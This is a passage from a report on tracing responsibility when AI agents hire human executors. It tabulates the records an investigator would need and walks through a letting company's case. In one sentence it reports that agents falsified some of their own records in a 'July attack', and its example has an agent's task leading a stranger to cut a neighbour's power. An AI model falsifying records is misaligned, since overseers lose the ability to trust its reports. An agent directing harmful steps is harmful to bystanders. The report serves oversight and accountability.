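The table shows a mismatch between legal protection and risk. An employee of a shop with an AI manager gets the most legal help, even though they already have an employer to complain to. A stranger who receives a one-line instruction may have only the right to know that software sent it, and in most of the United States may not have even that right.

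### Records an investigator would need

When harm gets past every other control point, records determine whether anyone can assign responsibility for it. An investigator would need the following.

| Record | Usual holder | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal, settings and later changes | Deployer | What the deployer wanted and allowed |
| Model version, standing instructions and safety tests | Developer | Whether the developer could have expected the failure |
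| The agent's inputs, outputs and use of tools | Deployer or developer | Who or what chose the step, and with what information |
| All versions of the posting, and the account's other tasks | Marketplace | How the agent divided the plan |
| Messages, photographs and calls | Executor, marketplace | What the executor knew, asked and did |
| Verified identities and login history | Marketplace, banks | Who controlled the account |
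| Approvals, warnings and reports | Deployer, developer, marketplace | Who could have stopped the plan, and when |
| Payments | Marketplace, banks | Which executors worked on the same plan |

In the letting company's case, the log would show that the agent had access to the email but never opened it. The company's settings would show whether it had required approval for work on the power supply. The executor's phone would show that the message didn't mention a neighbour. These records point to the company and perhaps the developer, whereas security footage of the basement would show only the stranger.

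Investigators can use the same records to tell a crime from an accident. If the deployer asked in the first prompt for the neighbour's power to go off, the deployer wanted the harm. If the deployer asked only for a flat by Friday, investigators have to find out where the dangerous step came from.

People need evidence beyond an agent's own account to check its work. Zhu and Cai count success and compliance as verifiable only when people can check them against such evidence. Agents falsified some of their records in the July attack, which is also a good reason to store logs where the agent can't change them. If the posting, the messages and the payment shared a task number, an investigator could connect them without guessing which ones belong to the same plan.

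The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the time people have to sue over an injury, which is usually two years in California and three in England. Keeping everything for three years would threaten privacy, since the records could show the insides of strangers' homes and the movements of thousands of workers. A marketplace could keep a small permanent record of who hired whom, for what and when, and block access to the messages and photographs unless someone reports harm or a court asks for them. In the meantime, executors can protect themselves by keeping a copy of the instruction on their own phones.
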